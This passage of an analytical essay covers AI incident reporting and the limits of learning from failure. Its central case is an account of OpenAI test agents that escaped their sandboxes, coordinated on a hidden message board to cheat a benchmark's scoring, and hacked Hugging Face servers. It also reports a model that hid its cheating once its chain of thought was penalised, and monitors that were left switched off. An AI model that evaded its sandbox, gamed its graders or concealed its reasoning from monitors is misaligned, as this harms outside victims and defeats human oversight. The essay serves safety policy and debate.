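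There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A detailed account of a break-in could help others repeat it. Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a runway. These are reasons to delay or edit some reports, but they don't justify permanently hiding what failed from other developers.

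When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI let independent researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

California may widen the duty. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the state's recommendations included broader incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of development (Governor of California,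 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are still proposals, and the narrower duty remains the law.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide that a chatbot contributed to could qualify, if someone establishes the link. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to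 health. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate duty to report to national authorities, but the EU has moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

European officials also have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act doesn't require them to publish individual reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that European officials may share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so an American regulator could learn lessons from Europe that aren't made public.

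| | American aviation | California | EU, most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Crew, controllers, mechanics | Developers must, the public may | Developers |
| Near misses | Yes, the main purpose | Only some cases of deception | Mostly no, since harm must follow |
| Who sees a report | Anyone, once NASA has removed the names | State officials, and others they choose | The AI Office and national authorities |
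| What stays secret | The reporter's identity | Nearly everything except yearly totals | Trade secrets and confidential details |

### Adding up what individual people report

None of these AI duties gives the father with the blood thinner much of a role. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would give him one. Anyone affected by a particular AI product, including a user's relatives, could report what happened to them. Whoever runs the system would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, having decided beforehand which ones call for action.

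Their model is the American system for reporting bad reactions to vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination doesn't show that the vaccine caused it, since people also get heart inflammation for other reasons, but an unusual number of reports led to further investigation. Suppose a chatbot usually draws 20 reports a week about its advice on medicines, then 60 in the week after an update. Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, but a news story about chatbots and medicines could, so somebody still has to read the reports before blaming the update.

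Social media already reveals some faults. Online complaints helped OpenAI notice the flattering update, but flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues expect people to miss faults that affect a small group or don't make a good post. They also found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on ChatGPT's Reddit forum seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone counting those posts could have seen the change almost as it happened, many months before OpenAI wrote about it.

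According to Dai and colleagues, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases cover many products, which makes it hard to learn how any one of them behaves. A developer could run such a system and check each report against its chat records, but it could also keep the results private. A government agency or a charity could publish the results, but it would depend on people to send in their conversations.

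Many people would have to learn that they can report at all. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study carried out with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. Common problems were hard-to-find feedback buttons and unclear wording.

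## Whether learning by failure stays defensible as failures grow more severe

In the example of the chatbot that harmed 40 people before its company fixed it, the fix spared 2,920 people over the following year, or 73 for each person harmed. Suppose every one of those injuries had been ten times as bad. The harm suffered would rise tenfold, but so would the harm prevented, and the ratio would still be 73. If s is the severity of one injury, the net gain is

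2,920s − 40s = 2,880s,

which is positive whether the injury is a stomach ache or a death. By this sum, severity has no bearing on whether a company should learn from its failures. The sum even favours learning from dangerous products, since the gain grows with s.

Severity matters whenever the company has a safer way to learn. A four-day test might have found the fault. If so, the early release caused 40 extra injuries in return for delivering four million answers sooner. Those answers don't become more useful as the injuries get worse, so the release is worthwhile only if one injury is less than 100,000 times as bad as one delayed answer.

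The harder case is a fault that no test would have found. Weighing the harm against the benefit then relies on assumptions that are reasonable for a bad recipe but often don't hold for more severe failures.

### What severe failures do to the sum

A user who spends a week in hospital can recover, and the company can pay for the treatment and lost wages. If it compensates everyone it harms, learning from failures may leave nobody worse off. But it can't compensate someone who dies. Releasing the product and fixing it after it fails may still do more good than harm overall, with all the benefits going to other people. Some harms are also too large for any company to pay for.

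The 40 injuries came a few at a time, and the company recognised the fault after the fifth. If the chatbot were instead harmless on all but one day in 100,000, and each of its million uses that day injured somebody, the average would still be ten injuries a day. But the company would learn of the fault from a million injuries at once, too late for the first injuries to help protect anyone else. Such simultaneous harm is more likely when many hospitals or banks rely on the same model, because they can all fail in the same hour.

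A company may also notice a fault too late. If the injury takes two years to appear, the chatbot harms 7,340 people before the fix, and it takes about two and a half years after the fix to prevent harm to as many. Such a delay could occur with children who grow up confiding in an artificial companion, since any damage to their friendships might not show until they are adults.

The lesson also has to stay useful. The chatbot's fix spares eight people a day, so after five days it has spared as many people as the original 40. But a company may replace a model within months, and the fix may not suit the new one. Some failures are also nearly unique. If an AI agent wrecks a hospital's records through a flaw in one old computer system, the hospital will replace that system, and knowing about the flaw will protect hardly anyone.

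### Failures that end the learning

After the most severe failures, nobody could apply the lesson. Human extinction is the clearest example, and an AI system that people could no longer switch off or change would be another.

Suppose a developer builds a series of increasingly capable models, and each one carries a 1 percent chance of a severe failure. The chance of building n models without such a failure is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 percent for 100 models. This assumes the risk stays constant, and the result changes a great deal if it doesn't.

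| Steps taken | Risk stays at 1% | Risk shrinks by a twentieth at each step | Risk grows by a fiftieth at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% survive | 92% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 83% | 43% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 4% |

Learning can therefore help even with this kind of risk, if it comes from something other than the fatal failure and lowers the risk faster than growing capability raises it. The three columns are almost the same after ten steps, so a developer could not tell from surviving that long which column described its situation.

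A longer record would not settle the matter either. By the rule of three, a hundred steps without disaster rule out only a risk above about 3 percent per step. Anyone who survived to examine the record would also find no disasters in it, however dangerous the steps had been.

### Trial and error and its critics

Aaron Wildavsky, from whom van de Poel took the idea of resilience, gave the best-known defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed the rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. He argued that people who follow this rule never discover the dangers they failed to imagine, and give up wealth and knowledge that would help them cope with surprises. He accepted prevention where people understand a danger well and know how to avert it, but he preferred many small and varied trials, so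 that most errors would be small too.

In a 1980 article on nuclear power, the philosopher Robert Goodin had already argued that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people will recognise them quickly enough to correct them. Wildavsky's preference for small trials partly answers this objection, but it also makes his work, like Popper's, hard to use in defence of a company that releases one model to hundreds of millions of people.

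In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. He wrote that people can't manage such risks by trial and error because they would have no opportunity to learn from the error, which follows almost directly from his definition. The dispute is over which AI failures, if any, would be existential, and whether smaller failures would give useful warning of them.

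Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the warning would not be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can experiment freely while AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, but that their methods must then work on the first system that could. A system able to overpower people would have options that no earlier system had. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground for years, but they can't go up and repair it when something breaks in flight.

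In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he argued that researchers can learn something useful about it from earlier experiments and failures. Weaker models can cheat, deceive and resist correction too, and researchers can study why they do it and which remedies work.

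The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a single critical attempt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI spreads slowly through society because organisations have to change how they work before they can rely on it. People therefore have time to respond, and they decide how much power to hand over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, including stronger defences and the capacity to limit damage and recover, over policies that keep advanced AI in a few hands. They worry that those policies would create single points of failure.

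Resilience is a good answer to failures that people can survive, whatever their cause, but not to one that destroys the capacity to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies on such a failure being unlikely or slow to arrive. Their argument about slow adoption is also weaker for a developer's own experiments, because a company can give an untested model a lot of computing power and access to its internal systems without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

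### When small failures predict large ones

Safety engineers have argued about claims like Christiano's since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, estimated that industrial workplaces had 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. If that ratio held, a factory with 30 accidents without injury a year could expect a major injury about once a decade, and reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones.

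The ratio is useful only if large and small accidents have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had relied heavily on its personal injury rate to measure safety, and that rate had been improving. But preventing slips does not make an overfilled tower of petrol components less likely to explode. Similarly, reducing a chatbot's wrong answers about medicines does not by itself make it less likely to help someone build a weapon.

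People also have to treat small failures as bad news. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets after several flights. The shuttles had returned safely each time, and NASA's managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. A near miss is evidence of danger but also evidence that the last safeguard worked, so an organisation under pressure to continue can always treat it as reassurance.

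AI adds a difficulty that refineries don't have, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A fix can also remove the warning and leave the danger in place. In 2025, OpenAI researchers (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) reported on a model that cheated at coding tasks and wrote down its intention to do so in its chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model produces before it answers. When they penalised those notes too heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so anyone counting the admissions would have thought it was improving.

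Small failures are most informative about large ones when they share a cause, when someone investigates that cause, and when the system can't behave differently at higher stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the last condition to fail. Their critics can't rule this out with evidence from weaker models alone, but that evidence is still useful, because a developer whose models already cheat in small ways has good reason to expect trouble from stronger ones.

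### The limits OpenAI sets itself

In its March 2025 statement of principles, OpenAI defended iterative deployment but did not claim that it should learn everything by releasing its models. It described failures ranging from ones that affect a single person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, even if a dangerous behaviour has not yet appeared in the real world.

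The company acknowledged that the risks of some future model might become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It would then probably test the model in secure, controlled settings. It might release the model only to trusted users or into constrained environments, or withhold it and release tools it had developed. It would layer its safeguards so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed.

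These limits partly answer the objection that iterative deployment treats every failure as a lesson. But OpenAI decides when a risk is unacceptable, and the statement does not define a threshold. The plan also treats a controlled setting as the safe alternative to release. One such setting failed in July 2026, and many of the people who had to deal with the consequences had nothing to do with OpenAI.

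### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, to decide which safeguards they would need after release. It tested them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The main model was a research model that the company never meant to release.

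Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

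Within four hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to work out the answers to the tasks without solving them. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Greenblatt, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's own version of the scoring program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

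The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a customer's application at another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account on a third service. Some of the login credentials they used belonged to Hugging Face users who had left them exposed on the internet.

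Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The company published it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Staff had worked around the clock to remove the intruders, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. The company hired outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, and apologised for any disruption. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, which many other organisations download and run. If the agents had altered them, the damage could have spread far beyond one company.

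Hugging Face's defence also showed resilience. Its own AI tools alerted staff to the attack and helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But when staff first sent the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Safeguards that protect most people therefore hindered the victim of a model running without them, and the company had to use a model with published weights on its own machines.

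Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent affects blame but doesn't reduce the work of recovering. Most of the damage was reversible, since a company can rebuild a server and replace a password. But it can't make someone else forget private code, although it may be able to get the copies deleted.

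### The warnings OpenAI missed

The break-in supports Christiano's side of the argument in one respect, because smaller failures with the same causes came first and OpenAI saw several of them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not know about the board |
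| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the tests need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed testing |
| 19 July | A further alert, as agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

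The agents set up a new message board on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The company had removed the agents' means of communicating without understanding why they were communicating. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

Some of the reasons it found concern training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched their environment for hidden files and grading code, and they sometimes earned rewards for answers they got this way. Agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack came from those 198. The long-running model that OpenAI had paused earlier in the year had shown the same persistence when it met a restriction.

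Other causes were simpler. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but had not switched them on for these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they work. In a later test, the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure while it worked on ExploitGym.

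OpenAI had a reason to leave some of these protections off. If a model refuses to hack, testers can't measure how well it can hack, and a company that underestimates that ability will release the model with weak safeguards. But this reason applies only to protections that change what the model does. A monitor that alerts a person would have barely affected the measurement.

Testing before release is usually a better way to learn than waiting for failures after it, but some tests can themselves harm outsiders. Testing whether a chatbot flatters people puts nobody outside the laboratory at risk, whereas a hacking test can endanger computers across the internet if the sandbox has a flaw. Developers can reduce this danger by replacing real tools with simulated ones, as OpenAI does for coding agents in its Deployment Simulation method, though a simulated server can't reveal every way into a real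 one.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that rules that only block dangerous releases are inadequate, because a company's other activities can be dangerous too. For example, no rule about release would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the main model involved was never going to be released.

### A warning shot or a foreseeable accident

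OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It quarantined the research model and paused some training of new models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' chains of thought when tests or training give them tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

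According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers.

The phrase "warning shot" describes the effect accurately, but it is more doubtful as an excuse, because people are supposed to learn something new from a warning shot. OpenAI already knew that its agents were reaching the internet and using a message board. In July it mainly learned how much damage they could do if nobody stopped them, and it learned this on another company's servers.

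California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a stronger version of this criticism when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled such tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* reports that Bonta also wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead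 of safety". No court has ruled on the claims.

Accounts seem to differ about who discovered the attack. The California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own security alert led it to the agents on 19 July, that it linked their activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already described the attack publicly by then, so both accounts could be partly right. The difference matters because a developer that can't detect attacks by its own agents depends on the victims to detect them.

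OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. Axios' reporting on Anthropic and Meta supports the first point. But that point is a risky defence against a charge that the harm was foreseeable, because if every laboratory had identified the problem beforehand, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for it.

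"Foreseeable" also needs a definition. The agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI could not have listed in advance. But it could have expected that agents trained to find unknown flaws might find some in their own sandbox. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger can be liable for its escape without having been able to predict which bar of the cage would break. For the same reason, strict liability for dangerous activities seems to fit this kind of test better than it fits an ordinary chatbot.

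Even if California wins, civil penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face may still bear the cost of the lesson.

### Anthropic's decision to delay training

OpenAI stopped training after its models had hurt someone else, whereas Anthropic delayed training without being prompted by a safety or security incident, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an announcement quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, or how reliably a model does what people intend. More than 100 technical employees moved to alignment and other safety-related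 work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The company continued to learn from failure, in this case somebody else's. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for slowing down. He conceded that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every developer of advanced models to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

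Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Iterative deployment rests on the same premise, but Amodei uses it to argue for waiting. A developer can keep studying the models it has without building the next one at full speed.

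A delay makes people wait longer for a better model, which could matter a great deal to a patient if the model would speed up medical research. Suppose a six-week delay costs the world $6 billion in lost benefits, and the failure Amodei fears would do $300 billion of damage. The delay is then worthwhile if it makes that failure at least two percentage points less likely. If the failure would end the chance to learn, a much smaller reduction would be enough. A delay also harms different people from those a break-in would harm. Anthropic risks its place in the market and its customers wait a little longer, while much of the protection goes to people who never chose to use its models.

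Some critics think the delay is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that the driver ought to stop, but Amodei has offered to slow to 85. He mainly criticizes a related promise that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that such a wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

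In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

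Much of this disagreement is about how close developers are to catastrophe. Westover compares a developer to a driver approaching a cliff. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, waiting to brake until the car is near it is a bad idea, because the brakes may work less well than expected. OpenAI had a similar experience in July. Its staff had several chances to stop the tests, and by the time they began to, the agents had been inside another company's systems for days.

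The six-week pause is therefore a step in the right direction, but probably too small a step for the dangers Amodei himself describes. It is also hard to verify. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later training stages anyway, which outsiders can't determine from an essay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, who could check whether training really stopped and whether the model's security and alignment have improved enough by January for training to resume.
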